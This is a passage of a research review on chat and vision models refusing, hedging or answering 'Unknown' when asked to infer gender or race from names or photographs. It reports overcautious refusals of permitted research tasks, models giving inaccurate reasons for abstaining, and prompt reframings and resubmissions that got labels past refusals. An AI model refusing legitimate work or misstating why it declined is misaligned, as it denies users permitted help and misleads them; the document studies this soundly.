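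The two studies don't show that chat models stopped objecting to gender classification between 2023 and 2026. Alexopoulos and colleagues did not report how often ChatGPT objected or exactly which wordings led to objections, so there is no earlier rate to compare with the 0.0% objection rate for Haiku, Gemini and Qwen. The studies also used different names, and none of those three models comes from OpenAI. ChatGPT did not always object in the early years either, since Sebo got a gender for every physician from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

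The "Unknown" option may also have reduced the number of explicit refusals in 2026, because a model that would otherwise have refused can pick "Unknown" and still follow the instructions. The option doesn't prevent every refusal, since Haiku had it when it refused to classify voters by race. A proper before-and-after test would require sending the same names and prompt to an old and a new version of one model, and the vendor may no longer offer the old one.

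### Uncertainty about the name

The three main possible explanations for a missing label are real uncertainty about the name, safety training, and a reaction to demographic words. More than one may affect the same reply.

Much of the evidence suggests that models decline to classify gender because of uncertainty. With the same instruction, Haiku answered "Unknown" for 91.8% of the Chinese names but for only 4.3% of the authors, who mostly had Western names. A general tendency to avoid classifying people by gender would have affected both groups. Haiku and Gemini also labelled clear names more often than ambiguous ones. Among Chinese names for which more than 80% of bearers had the same gender, Haiku labelled 11.5% and Gemini 36.8%. Among those with a majority of 60% or less, they labelled 4.8% and 19.2%.

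But Haiku still left almost nine in ten of those clear names unlabelled. Either it had little information about them or its threshold for answering was very high. The prompt about which gender a name is more common for helps to separate these explanations. With that prompt, Haiku labelled all 200 names in a test where it had labelled only 16 before. If the original 16 labels stayed the same, about 95 of the 184 new ones were correct, or 52%. Haiku's "Unknown" answers therefore seem to have reflected a real lack of information about the names. The same calculation for Gemini gives about 82 correct labels out of 110 new ones, or 75%, so Gemini had left many names unlabelled that it could label with better-than-chance accuracy.

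### Safety training and demographic words

Chat models learn to refuse after their initial training on large bodies of text. Developers show them examples of requests with suitable replies, including refusals, and reward the replies that human or automated raters prefer. A model can then apply what it learned to requests that merely resemble those in its training. As von Recum and colleagues point out, developers keep most of this data private, so outsiders usually can't check whether it included requests to guess someone's gender or race.

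The race results are hard to explain without such training. In one test, Pipal and colleagues asked for a voter's "ethnic or cultural background" and replaced the usual categories with terms such as "European-descent" and "African-descent". Haiku labelled 1% of 200 voters, compared with 50% under the base prompt, while Gemini's coverage hardly changed (90% against 93%). The names were the same under both prompts, so uncertainty about them can't explain Haiku's drop. Haiku also labelled fewer voters when the prompt added their county, which should have made the task easier. The researchers suggest that a more detailed request looks more like a query about an identifiable person, though they did not test that explanation separately.

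Demographic keywords alone may also trigger refusals, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) conclude in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. They tested 21 models with downloadable weights on four sets of prompts, some harmful and some harmless, and collected more than 7.1 million replies. On one set, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts overall, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. In one case, a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B declined to give a reply that might seem discriminatory.

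Models varied widely in how often they refused a set of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, from 0.26% for DeepSeek-R1-7B to 40.7% for Airavata-7B. Models from the same family tended to behave alike across generations, which suggests that the developer's training methods matter more than model size.

The audit did not include requests to classify names, so it shows only that demographic words could have contributed to Haiku's refusals. Prompts about different groups also differ in more than the demographic word, and a stronger test would change only that word. If such words do contribute to refusals, a race prompt that lists "Black" and "Hispanic" is probably more likely to be refused than a gender prompt that lists "Male" and "Female".

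### Why the reply doesn't reveal the cause

A model may answer "Unknown" because it is uncertain or because it has learned to avoid the question, and the reply looks the same either way. Pipal and colleagues therefore leave open whether uncertainty or safety training explains Haiku's "Unknown" answers about race.

A longer reply isn't much more reliable as evidence of why a model declined. When a model adds that names can't reveal gender, it generates that sentence in the same way as any other text, and may be repeating a stock phrase from its training data. It might give the same explanation for Robin, which is ambiguous, as for Elizabeth, which nearly always belongs to a woman. Researchers learn more by keeping the names constant and changing one part of the prompt at a time. They can also include names that are almost always male or female, because uncertainty is unlikely to explain a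 missing label for those names.

### What developers have published

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published detailed specifications of how their models should behave, according to *SpecEval* (2025), which proposes a way to audit models against them. OpenAI's Model Spec describes what the company wants its models to refuse, but it doesn't apply to Haiku, an Anthropic model. OpenAI published the first version in 2024, after ChatGPT had produced its objections in the Olympic study.

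The overview to the October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) doesn't mention inferring gender or race from names. It rules out uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and "targeted or scaled exclusion", which are very different from counting women among authors. OpenAI also commits to protecting people's privacy "in their interactions with AI", but this refers to the models' users, not to people whose names are being classified. A warning about models that share inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person is more relevant. The suggested remedies include expressing uncertainty, which a model can do by answering "Unknown" without refusing the whole task.

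The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec had rules headed "Protect people's privacy" and "Uphold fairness" (thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). Someone could cite either against guessing a person's gender, but it's unclear from the headings whether a guess for a statistical study would break the rules.

According to OpenAI's announcement *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, models should follow instructions unless a request falls into a specific category that calls for a refusal or a "safe completion", a reply that helps without the harmful part. OpenAI intended one section of the spec, "Stay in bounds", to cover every reason for its models to refuse, so a model that declines to classify a name for any other reason is not behaving as intended. In the same announcement, OpenAI encourages thoughtful answers to culturally sensitive questions but rules out detailed instructions for violating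 someone's privacy.

A model can't verify the reason a user gives for a request, so whether the reason should count depends on the rule it would have to override. OpenAI ranks its rules by authority. "Root" rules, the highest level, mostly cover severe harm and illegal acts, and nothing a user writes can override them. A model can set aside "guidelines", the lowest level, because of cues in the conversation. OpenAI makes as many rules as possible guidelines to avoid being paternalistic. If only a guideline kept a model from assigning a gender label, a researcher's explanation could legitimately change the answer. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, by thezvi, reports that the first edition of the spec also had models assume "best intentions from the user or developer" by default.

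OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behaviour, so a refusal from one of them could result from following a rule or from failing to follow one. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published on the company's alignment blog, presents a set of tests to measure how well the models follow the Spec.

### How to count refusals

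Most replies to a classification prompt are a single word, so a program can check them against the permitted answers. Researchers then need a way to sort the replies that don't match.

Keyword matching searches for phrases such as "I can't" or "I'm sorry". It takes almost no computation, but it would count "I can't be certain, but probably female" as a refusal, although the reply contains a label. It would also miss the refusal "It's best to ask Robin". Al Hasan and Biswas decided against rule-based methods because they handle indirect refusals and partial answers badly.

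Human coders can handle such cases if they have a clear rule. Models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, so Li and colleagues told their coders to judge whether the reply delivers what the user asked for. Under that rule, "I shouldn't assume, but Robin is most likely male" counts as a label. Two coders agreed perfectly on which of 100 replies complied and on the reasons given in the others. Both had co-written the paper and refined the categories over several rounds of practice, so new coders would probably agree less often. Reading every reply is also impractical for a study with tens of thousands of names.

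A second chat model can read the replies instead. GPT-5.5 matched the human decision on compliance for 95 of the 100 replies, and on the reason for 72 of the 77 refusals. That is accurate enough when most replies are refusals, as in that test, but it can badly distort a low refusal rate. If 50 of 10,000 replies are refusals, and the second model finds them all but also mislabels 1% of the other 9,950 as refusals, it will count about 150, three times the true number. The second model may also refuse to classify some replies, as GPT-5.5 did for about 0.5% of those that Li and colleagues gave it.

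Some vendors' programming interfaces flag a refusal in a separate field or return an error when a safety filter blocks a request. These signals are easy to count, but they don't cover "Unknown" or hedged answers, which are returned as normal replies. Errors can also go uncounted. In the study by Li and colleagues, a safety filter blocked 2% of requests before the model replied, and the researchers left those cases out of their analysis of refusals. A script that skips failed requests would silently drop names in the same way. If it instead recorded every empty reply as a refusal, it would also count dropped connections.

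## How a stated purpose or extra facts change the answer

A researcher who gets too few labels from a chat model can add something to the prompt, such as the person's country or a sentence about the study. People often call these additions "context", a word that covers at least four different things. The table shows each one as a change to the question "Is Robin Lee male or female?"

| Kind of context | Example | What changes |
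|---|---|---|
| Fact about the person | "Robin lives in Sweden." | The evidence about Robin |
| Reason for asking | "I'm studying the gender gap in citations." | The apparent use of the answer |
| Everyday scenario | "I'm meeting Robin at the station." | The apparent use, and how sure the user needs to be |
| Reframed question | "Which gender usually has the name Robin?" | The question itself |

Of these changes, only the added fact gives the model more evidence about Robin's gender. If a stated reason changes the reply, it must do so in another way, perhaps by making the request seem harmless. A scenario can imply that a rough guess is enough, as when the user is meeting Robin at a station and needs to know whom to look for. The reframed question has a different correct answer because it asks about the name, which can be "usually male" even if Robin is a woman. Most real prompts combine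 several of these changes, so it is hard to tell which one affected the reply.

### Three prompts for 134,732 Olympic athletes

Alexopoulos and colleagues tried three ways of asking ChatGPT for the gender of athletes who competed in the Olympics between 1896 and 2016. The 134,732 athletes came from more than 230 teams, and about a quarter were women. The researchers checked a sample of names from each country and reversed the name order for countries whose lists put the surname first. If an athlete had competed for several countries, they kept only the first country.

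Alexopoulos and colleagues identify the model as ChatGPT-3.5 in their conference slides. Besides its objections, they mention that its replies came in inconsistent formats that a program could not easily read.

The first prompt gave a research purpose, with the explanation that inferring gender from a name "will help researchers to better understand policy implications to reduce stereotypes and discrimination". It allowed the answers "Male", "Female" and "Unknown", with a certainty score from 0 to 1. ChatGPT answered "Unknown" for a large share of the athletes, and the share depended heavily on which facts came with the first name.

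| Facts in the research prompt | Women "Unknown" | Men "Unknown" | Share of all athletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 17,106 | 52,506 | 52% |
| First name and country | 6,776 | 20,973 | 21% |
| First and last name | 23,208 | 88,304 | 83% |
| First and last name and country | 9,607 | 40,205 | 37% |

Adding the country more than halved the number of "Unknown" answers, as one would expect if ChatGPT had lacked evidence. Adding the surname increased the number, although a surname can hardly make a first name more ambiguous. With full names and no country, ChatGPT answered "Unknown" for roughly 69% of the women and 87% of the men. Women therefore made up around 45% of the athletes who got an answer other than "Unknown", compared with 25% of the whole set.

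The second prompt was the everyday question of which pronouns to use in a letter. ChatGPT hedged too often, so the researchers dropped this prompt and did not report how often it produced a label.

In the third prompt, the user had a made-up errand, which was to pick up a person with a given name, in some versions "from" a given country. The user then asked, "Am I more likely looking for a male or a female?" ChatGPT could answer only "Male" or "Female", with a certainty score and no other text. Stating the researchers' real reason had not produced labels, but this prompt did, and all of the paper's accuracy figures for ChatGPT come from it.

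| Facts in the pick-up prompt | F1, women | F1, men | Estimated share with no label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name | 91.34 | 95.80 | 3% |
| First name and country | 94.61 | 97.94 | 0.6% |
| First and last name | 93.52 | 97.20 | 2% |
| First and last name and country | 95.55 | 98.36 | 0.4% |

The last column is an estimate, because the paper does not report how many athletes the pick-up prompt left without a label. Recall for women is the share of women ChatGPT labelled correctly, and precision for men can be used to work out how many women it labelled male. The remaining women had no label. With full names and countries, ChatGPT labelled about 96.1% of the women correctly and about 3.5% incorrectly, which leaves 0.4% without a label. The same calculation for men also gives 0.4%. The numbers only add up if the paper's results table has the precision and recall headings swapped, which the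 paper's text also implies. The swap does not affect F1.

### What the country and surname added

When ChatGPT had only a first name, it was no better than the name-to-gender tools. Its F1 for women was 91.34, slightly below genderize.io's 92.05, and its F1 for men was the lowest of the four. With full name and country, ChatGPT came first for women and men. Namsor came second, with 92.76 for women and 97.50 for men. ChatGPT's lead therefore came from making better use of the extra facts. Adding the country to the first name raised F1 for women by 3.3 points for ChatGPT and 1.0 for Namsor, but lowered it by 0.5 for genderize.io.

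The most helpful fact depended on where the athletes came from. For women from China, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Japan, adding the country to the first name raised ChatGPT's F1 by 3.0 points, while adding the surname raised it by only 0.2. For women from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, adding the surname raised it by 0.8 points and adding the country by 0.2. One likely reason is that a country such as Japan indicates a naming tradition, whereas people in Canada have names from many traditions, which a surname can help to distinguish.

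The improvement probably did not come mainly from the model recalling particular athletes, though a full name and country might make that possible. More has been written about medallists, so recall should have helped them more than other athletes. But between the first-name version and the fullest one, F1 for women rose by 4.1 points for medallists and 4.3 for non-medallists.

More facts do not always improve the labels. You et al. tested names whose gender label had changed over the years, for which a year of birth ought to be especially useful. On the US names, all five chat models became less accurate when the prompt included the year. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 41.9% overall and from 31.8% to 3.9% on neutral names. The year did contain useful information, since it improved all three smaller models trained on labelled US names when they were tested on the main test set. The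 warning that came with the year may have caused some of the chat models' drop.

Results for race are mixed too. Dasanaike found that language models' accuracy on US voters was almost the same with and without the voters' location. In an earlier paper, *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records* (2026), Dasanaike reported that language models' best accuracy on voters in Florida and North Carolina was 84.7%, and 86.7% when the prompt included details such as party registration.

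Adding a detail to the prompt can make the labels more accurate but still bias a study's results. If a model uses party registration to infer race, and a researcher then compares party registration between races, some of the difference will come from how the model links party to race. Similarly, including a job title such as nurse in a gender prompt can shift the label, which would distort a later count of women by occupation. Researchers should therefore leave out of the prompt any fact they plan to compare across genders.

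### Did giving a reason bring the answers?

According to Alexopoulos and colleagues, ChatGPT responded once they had added context "to explain why we were interested in the answer". Their own results make this hard to accept as a full explanation, because the research prompt also gave a reason, and an honest one, yet did badly. The two prompts differed in several ways at once:

| | Research prompt | Pick-up prompt |
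|---|---|---|
| Reason | Research to reduce stereotypes and discrimination | Picking someone up |
| Question | Infer a gender from the name | Is a male or a female "more likely"? |
| Permitted answers | Male, Female, Unknown | Male, Female |
| Length | Long, with the input and output format repeated at the end | Four short sentences |

Any of these differences could explain why the pick-up prompt got more labels. The researchers mention the length and the change of task, and conclude that results can be very sensitive to the prompt. They did not test a research prompt without "Unknown" or a pick-up prompt with it.

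Giving a reason may still have ended refusals without producing many labels. ChatGPT may have refused often when the prompt gave no reason, then answered "Unknown" when the prompt gave a reason and offered that option. Nobody can check this without a refusal rate for each prompt.

The letter prompt also suggests that a harmless purpose is not always enough. Writing to someone is as ordinary as picking someone up at an airport, but ChatGPT handled the two requests differently. Suggesting "they" or advising the user to ask is a sensible reply to a letter writer's question about pronouns, but neither would help someone find a stranger at an airport.

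### Four prompts for 200 Chinese names

Pipal and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using the same 200 Chinese names with every prompt. They tried an academic framing as well as the base prompt, the majority-gender question and the prompt with five labelled examples. The academic framing added a system message (an instruction that developers send separately from the user's request) that described research on Chinese scholarly publishing.

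| Prompt | Haiku: coverage | Haiku: conditional accuracy | Gemini: coverage | Gemini: conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8% | 94% | 26% | 94% |
| Academic framing | 67% | 75% | 62% | 86% |
| Majority-gender question | 100% | 55% | 81% | 81% |
| Five labelled examples | 49% | 77% | 43% | 92% |

Adding a sentence or two about research raised Haiku's coverage from 8% to 67%, far more than chance could explain in a sample of 200. This is the best evidence that stating a purpose can get a model to answer questions about gender. The message also described the setting as Chinese publishing, so the test did not completely isolate the effect of the stated purpose. But that detail added little evidence about the names, because the base prompt already included the country code for China.

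With the academic framing, Haiku labelled 134 names and got about 100 right. If its original 16 labels stayed the same, about 72% of the 118 new ones were correct, well above chance. Haiku must therefore have had some information about many of the names for which it had answered "Unknown", although its near-chance result on the majority-gender question had suggested that it had little.

With the majority-gender question, Haiku must have changed some of the 134 labels it gave under the academic framing, as well as adding new ones. It got only about 110 of the 200 names right with this question. If it had kept all 134 labels, it could have been right on only about 10 of the other 66 names, which is much worse than guessing. Pipal and colleagues' appendix only summarizes the alternative prompts, so it is unclear whether this version still offered "Unknown". If it didn't, the question and the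 answer options changed together, as they had in the Olympic study.

In the race version of the test, with 200 North Carolina voters, academic framing raised Haiku's coverage from 50% to 82%, and so did five labelled examples given without a reason for the request. Haiku's conditional accuracy fell from 80% to 61% with the framing and to 59% with the examples. Gemini's coverage rose from 93% to 99% with the framing and to 95% with the examples.

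The matching results for race suggest that stating a purpose can change the answer without making the request seem more acceptable. Labeled examples indicate that the user expects a label even for uncertain names, and a description of a research project may do the same. For gender, examples had a smaller effect than the academic framing, so this expectation may not fully explain the framing's effect.

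### When extra context reduces answers

Context can also make a model answer less often. To see which facts mattered for race, Pipal and colleagues gave Haiku and Gemini different amounts of information about 2,000 voters, 500 from each of four racial groups.

| Facts in the prompt | Haiku: coverage | Haiku: conditional accuracy | Gemini: coverage | Gemini: conditional accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
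| First name | 9.9% | 96.0% | 56.7% | 70.2% |
| Surname | 28.8% | 92.9% | 70.3% | 79.4% |
| Full name | 53.8% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 79.7% |
| Full name and county | 31.1% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 81.0% |

Haiku labelled more voters as it received more of the name, which is consistent with it leaving voters unlabelled when it was unsure. When the county was added, Haiku labelled about 450 fewer. The county was useful evidence, since Gemini labelled more voters with it and was slightly more accurate. Pipal and colleagues suspect that the county made the request look too much like a question about an identifiable person.

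The Olympic research prompt shows a similar pattern for gender. Adding a surname to the first name raised the share of "Unknown" answers from 52% to 83%, and a full name identifies a person far better than a first name. Adding a country as well lowered the share to 37%, even though it narrows down the person's identity further. A country may be too broad to make the request seem intrusive, while still showing which naming tradition applies. In the pick-up prompt, the surname improved F1 and slightly reduced the estimated share without a label, so the surname's effect depended on the rest of the prompt.

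Softer wording can also backfire. Terms such as "European-descent" in the race prompt cut Haiku's coverage to 1% but hardly affected Gemini's, so a researcher who tested only Gemini would have thought the terms harmless.

### Personas in text classification

Another kind of added context is a persona, an instruction to answer as a certain kind of person would. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested how personas affect refusals when models classify harmless requests. They combined 15 personas with nine wordings and ran the resulting prompts on 16 small and medium-sized downloadable models. The three tasks were judging offensiveness, judging politeness and deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. A typical prompt asked whether "a Black person" would classify a text as offensive.

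Models refused 14.7% of the persona prompts about offensiveness, 5.6% of those about politeness and 1.4% of those about logic. On the offensiveness task, adding a persona raised Gemma2-9B's refusal rate from almost zero to 13.2% and Qwen1.5-32B's from zero to 17.3%.

Refusal rates also varied with the type of persona. Across models and tasks, they averaged 14.7% for a Black persona and 12.3% for a White one, but only 4.5% for a woman and 4.3% for a man. Similarly, Haiku explicitly refused to label people by race but not by gender. The comparison is loose because a persona describes an imagined rater, not the person whose race or gender the model has to infer.

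Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also varied how firmly the prompt demanded a label. An "unforced" prompt let the model add an explanation. Stricter versions told it to give only the label, and the strictest added that it had to pick one of the options. This made a very large difference for some models. On the offensiveness task, Qwen1.5-32B refused 52% of the unforced prompts and Gemma2-9B refused 40%. Since a third of all prompts were unforced, nearly all of the two models' refusals came from unforced prompts.

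The paper concludes that models refuse more often when the prompt doesn't force them to answer, but its figures for Llama2-13B show the opposite. That model refused 74% of the unforced prompts and 87% of all prompts, so it must have refused more often when the prompt demanded a label. Demanding a label can therefore reduce refusals in one model and increase them in another.

The model had the largest effect on refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused much less than older ones, but Gemma2 refused more than the first Gemma. A prompt that stopped ChatGPT from refusing in 2023 may have no effect on a newer model or one from another company.

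### Three explanations

Added context could lead a model to give more labels by changing the task, by making the request seem less harmful, or by changing the permitted answers. All three explanations can be true at once, and some evidence supports each.

The pick-up prompt may have worked because it changed the task. A slight difference in probability is enough to answer which gender is "more likely", while stating a person's gender may require near certainty. The answer "male, probably" also doesn't claim to know the person's identity, which removes one possible objection. The majority-gender question also concerns what is typical, and it got the highest coverage from both models in the Chinese test. But the academic framing brought many labels too, apparently without changing the question.

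A research purpose may help because it makes the request seem less harmful. Developers' rules allow for this to some extent, since a model may set aside certain defaults for a reason it can't verify. Haiku's reaction to the county and to the revised racial terms is also hard to explain unless it is somewhat sensitive to how a request looks. The explanation fits gender less well, because Haiku never explicitly refused a gender request, and academic framing replaced "Unknown" answers rather than refusals. It also can't explain why, for race, examples given without a reason worked as well as the academic framing.

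An experiment on a different kind of question supports the third explanation, a change in the permitted answers. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three recent models 1,000 logic problems, each with a definite answer of "True" or "False". When they added "Unknown" as a third option and changed nothing else, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points.

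Even an irrelevant third option had a similar effect. When "Triangular" replaced "Unknown", the models chose it for more than 30% of the harder problems and for 14% to 21% of the easier ones. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean", another random word, "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The models had apparently learned to use an extra option to express uncertainty.

The models could solve many of the problems on which they had chosen "Unknown". When Ling and colleagues removed that option and repeated those problems, the models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when asked why they had abstained, the models described the problem as objectively unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases. A model's statement that a name "could be either" may be just as unreliable.

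Some of the abstentions reflected difficulty, since 66% is lower than the models' accuracy on the full set of problems. The effect was also small for general multiple-choice questions with four answers, where the models rarely chose "Unknown". Gender prompts with two labels look more like the true-or-false problems, but none of these studies repeated the test with names.

If the effect does carry over, the "Unknown" option alone could have caused many of the missing labels in the Olympic research prompt. It can't have caused all of the variation, because the option was always present and the share of "Unknown" answers still ranged from 21% to 83% depending on the facts supplied. The answer options may determine whether the model can easily avoid giving a gender, while the facts and the wording affect how often it does so.

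### An experiment to separate them

To find out which part of a prompt matters, a researcher needs a factorial experiment, which combines every version of each part with every version of the others. Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2024) provide a template in *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways*. They tested two versions of each of four prompt parts, which made 16 prompts for most tasks. With three models and four sets of texts, the experiment produced 362,928 annotations.

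The same addition to a prompt can have opposite effects on different models. When Atreja and colleagues added definitions of the categories for news headlines, the share of usable replies rose from 89.8% to 98.5% for ChatGPT but fell from 40.4% to 0.7% for Google's PaLM2, which often refused. They analysed only one part of the prompt at a time and left open whether the parts influence each other, which is the main question to answer for gender prompts.

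A version for names could vary four parts:

| Part of the prompt | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reason or scenario | None; a neutral sentence of similar length; a research purpose; picking someone up; sending unwanted messages to women |
| Question | "What gender is this person?"; "Which gender usually has this name?" |
| Permitted answers | Male/Female; Male/Female/Unknown |
| Facts | First name; full name and country |

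This makes 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 prompts, or 40,000 requests per model for 1,000 names. The cost would be modest, since Pipal and colleagues paid about $28 in total to send roughly 40,000 names to each of Haiku and Gemini. The neutral sentence tests whether any extra text has an effect. The objectionable purpose also tests the effect of perceived harm, because a model that responds to the likely use of its answer should label fewer names when that use is bad.

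Every name should appear in all 40 prompts, each time in a fresh conversation, so that differences between names can't distort the comparison. The sample should draw on several naming traditions and include names that nearly always belong to women, names that nearly always belong to men, and ambiguous names. With 1,000 names, the standard error of the difference in coverage between any two prompts would be at most 3.2 percentage points. Using several paraphrases of each version would reduce the risk that a result depends on one phrase, but would require more requests.

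The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Changed task | The question about the name gets more labels, even with no reason and with "Unknown" available |
| Lower perceived harm | The research purpose gets more labels than the neutral sentence, and the objectionable purpose gets fewer, even for unambiguous names |
| Changed answer options | Removing "Unknown" gets more labels, whatever the reason or question |

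The analysis should also measure interactions, where the effect of one part of the prompt depends on another. Suppose, with invented figures, that stating a research purpose raises coverage from 20% to 60% when "Unknown" is an available answer, but only from 95% to 97% when it is not. The purpose adds 40 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, so the interaction is 2 − 40 = −38 points. A researcher who tested only one set of answers would find either a large effect or almost none, depending on the set.

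The researcher should count labels, explicit refusals, "Unknown" answers and hedged answers separately, because coverage alone would not show all these differences. The most informative cases would be unambiguous names, such as Elizabeth, that get "Unknown" when the option is available. If removing the option produces the correct label, the model probably failed to give that label before because "Unknown" was available. If removing it produces a refusal or advice to ask the person, "Unknown" was probably an implicit refusal, and the researcher can check whether stating a purpose prevents it.

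## Refusals when the model is shown a face

Many chat models now accept pictures, so a researcher can upload a photograph and ask whether the person in it is male or female. The labels and the kinds of missing label are the same as for names, but the model can use hair, clothing and facial features instead of only what it has learned about people with a particular name. A face has no majority gender as a name does, so tests rely on self-reports or on coders' judgements of how someone looks, and a person's appearance may not match their gender.

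A photograph shows one particular person, whereas thousands of people can share a first name. Asking a model to classify a face is therefore similar to asking it to identify someone, and developers have written separate rules for images. *An Early Evaluation of GPT-4V(ision)* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI instructed GPT-4V, a 2023 version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to refuse requests for a person's identity or for sensitive traits such as age and race. The model was also supposed to refuse inferences that the picture didn't support.

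### GPT-4V's refusals in 2023

Wu and colleagues tested these rules with GQA, a public set of questions about everyday photographs. They chose questions with words related to gender, race or age. GPT-4V refused 10 of the 20 gender questions, 4 of the 11 race questions and 4 of the 25 age questions.

Eight of the ten refused gender questions asked for someone's gender directly, as in "Is the young person female or male?" The other two stated the person's gender and asked about something else. GPT-4V refused to answer "Which side of the photo is the male person on?" but answered "On which side of the photo is the female pedestrian?", though both ask only for a location. The word "male" may have triggered the refusal, but the photographs also differed, and with so few questions the difference could be due to chance.

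Refusals also lowered GPT-4V's test scores. On a random sample of 20 GQA questions, it refused four and got 11 right, while Qwen-VL-Chat, a downloadable model, got 15 right. GPT-4V beat Qwen-VL-Chat on the other seven image datasets in the comparison. With three worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4V's GQA score rose to 16, though it is unclear how much of the gain came from fewer refusals.

### 630 faces and 20 stated identities

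In *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4V's refusals depended on who was asking. They used 630 single-face images from YouTube and TikTok posts about vaccination and climate change. They published the persona experiment in a journal in 2026 as *Refusal as silence*.

For each image, GPT-4V was asked to choose between female and male using 21 prompts. One prompt had no persona. The other 20 began with a statement of the user's race and gender, such as "Racially, I identify as Asian, and I am transgender." These statements combined five racial groups with four descriptions: a woman, a man, transgender and non-binary.

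GPT-4V refused far more often when the user said they were transgender or non-binary. Averaged over the five racial groups, it refused 42% of requests from transgender personas and 31% from non-binary ones. The lowest rate among these ten personas was 18%, which was higher than the rate for any persona described as a man or a woman.

The researchers then tried to reduce the refusals by resubmitting the refused images until the refusal rate stopped falling and, separately, by adding a line saying that the request was for education and research only.

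| Stated identity | Refused at first | Drop after repeats (points) | Drop with research line (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White transgender | 56.0% | 18 | 17 |
| Asian transgender | 46.3% | 18 | 10 |
| Black transgender | 39.7% | 11 | 9 |
| Hispanic transgender | 38.2% | 19 | 3 |
| Native American transgender | 32.1% | 15 | 6 |
| Black non-binary | 40.4% | 24 | 19 |
| Asian non-binary | 39.4% | 16 | 14 |
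| White non-binary | 30.5% | 23 | 7 |
| Hispanic non-binary | 25.4% | 10 | 6 |
| Native American non-binary | 18.0% | 10 | 0 |

Many refusals were partly random. With the Asian transgender persona, GPT-4V refused 291 images at first but labelled 115 of them on a later attempt with the same prompt. Because only the refused images were retried, the refusal rate could not rise and was almost certain to fall.

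This randomness also makes the effect of the research line hard to judge. For every persona, the line reduced refusals by less than simple repetition did. If the researchers added it only when resubmitting refused images, the second attempt alone could explain the whole drop. If they ran all 630 images again with the line, the drop is better evidence that a stated purpose helps. The article doesn't specify which they did.

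### Refusals to explain a label

In a second task, Luo and colleagues told GPT-4V that an image depicted a female or a male, using the label it had given the image earlier, and asked which features were associated with that gender. With no persona in the prompt, it refused to explain 31.8% of the female labels and 32.3% of the male ones. Refusal rates for transgender personas were lower, averaging 26.2% and 23.2%, so the effect of stating an identity depended on the task.

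As with names, the stated reason for a refusal is weak evidence of its cause. The usual refusal was "I can't provide information about the identity or personal details of real people", which doesn't fit the request well, because the prompt had already supplied the gender and asked only about visible features. Some refusals were instead about the diversity of gender expression, but these appeared at random across personas.

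### What the persona experiment can show

The 20 persona prompts used the same images and differed only in the words for race and gender, so the large gaps between personas almost certainly come from those words. The prompt without a persona is a poorer baseline because it was worded differently. It asked directly whether the image showed a female or a male, while the persona prompts included the phrase "my response is" and demanded a single digit.

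That phrase also makes the result harder to interpret. GPT-4V may have treated it as an instruction to answer as the described person would, in which case a refusal to choose between female and male could imitate how a non-binary person might respond. Alternatively, the word "transgender" may have triggered refusals regardless of whom it described. A prompt that mentioned a transgender colleague instead of a transgender user would help distinguish these explanations.

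The identity words affected refusal rates mainly when the question was about gender. When the same personas asked GPT-4V to name the emotion in each image, refusal rates didn't differ by persona. The experiment didn't test how GPT-4V treats transgender users who don't mention their identity, or whether it refuses more often when the person in the picture is transgender.

### Accuracy on photographs

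Chat models can usually label gender correctly from a clear photograph, so a refusal is less likely to come from inability than it was with Chinese names in Latin letters. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on 10,954 images from FairFace, a collection of face photographs balanced by race. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both labelled 95.9% correctly, LLaVA-NeXT 95.3%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 94.9% and PaliGemma 93.6%. A specialized classifier trained on FairFace reached 94.4%.

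These figures measure agreement with the annotators who labelled the photographs, not with the gender of the people in them. They also don't show how often the models would refuse an ordinary question about gender. Some models declined to give a person's race until the researchers reworded the prompt, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash received the gender question as part of that reworded prompt.

GPT-4V was also accurate when it answered. Luo and colleagues found that it correctly identified 96% of the women and 97% of the men in 87 images that three trained researchers had labelled.

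High accuracy is less reassuring when the picture contains no evidence of gender. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) tested four downloadable models on generated images of faceless or obscured figures in 15 occupations. A human annotator had discarded any image with visible gender markers. One prompt was "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The models answered mostly "male". Forcing a choice can therefore replace missing labels with errors that mostly go in one direction.

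### Refusals by the pictured person's group

Refusals may also depend on who is in the image. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, tested this for race and ethnicity with six models, all from 2024 or earlier. They generated ten images for each of five groups and wrote ten questions that didn't mention race or gender, such as "Describe this person" and "What kind of personality might this person have?" Each model answered every question about every image ten times, giving 1,000 replies per group from each model.

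The table shows the percentage of replies from three of the models that were refusals. The other three models refused in at most 2.2% of replies for any group.

| Group in the image | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2-VL | Phi-3.5-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 1.6 | 50.8 | 64.7 |
| Black | 1.0 | 35.4 | 54.4 |
| Hispanic | 1.4 | 41.4 | 60.5 |
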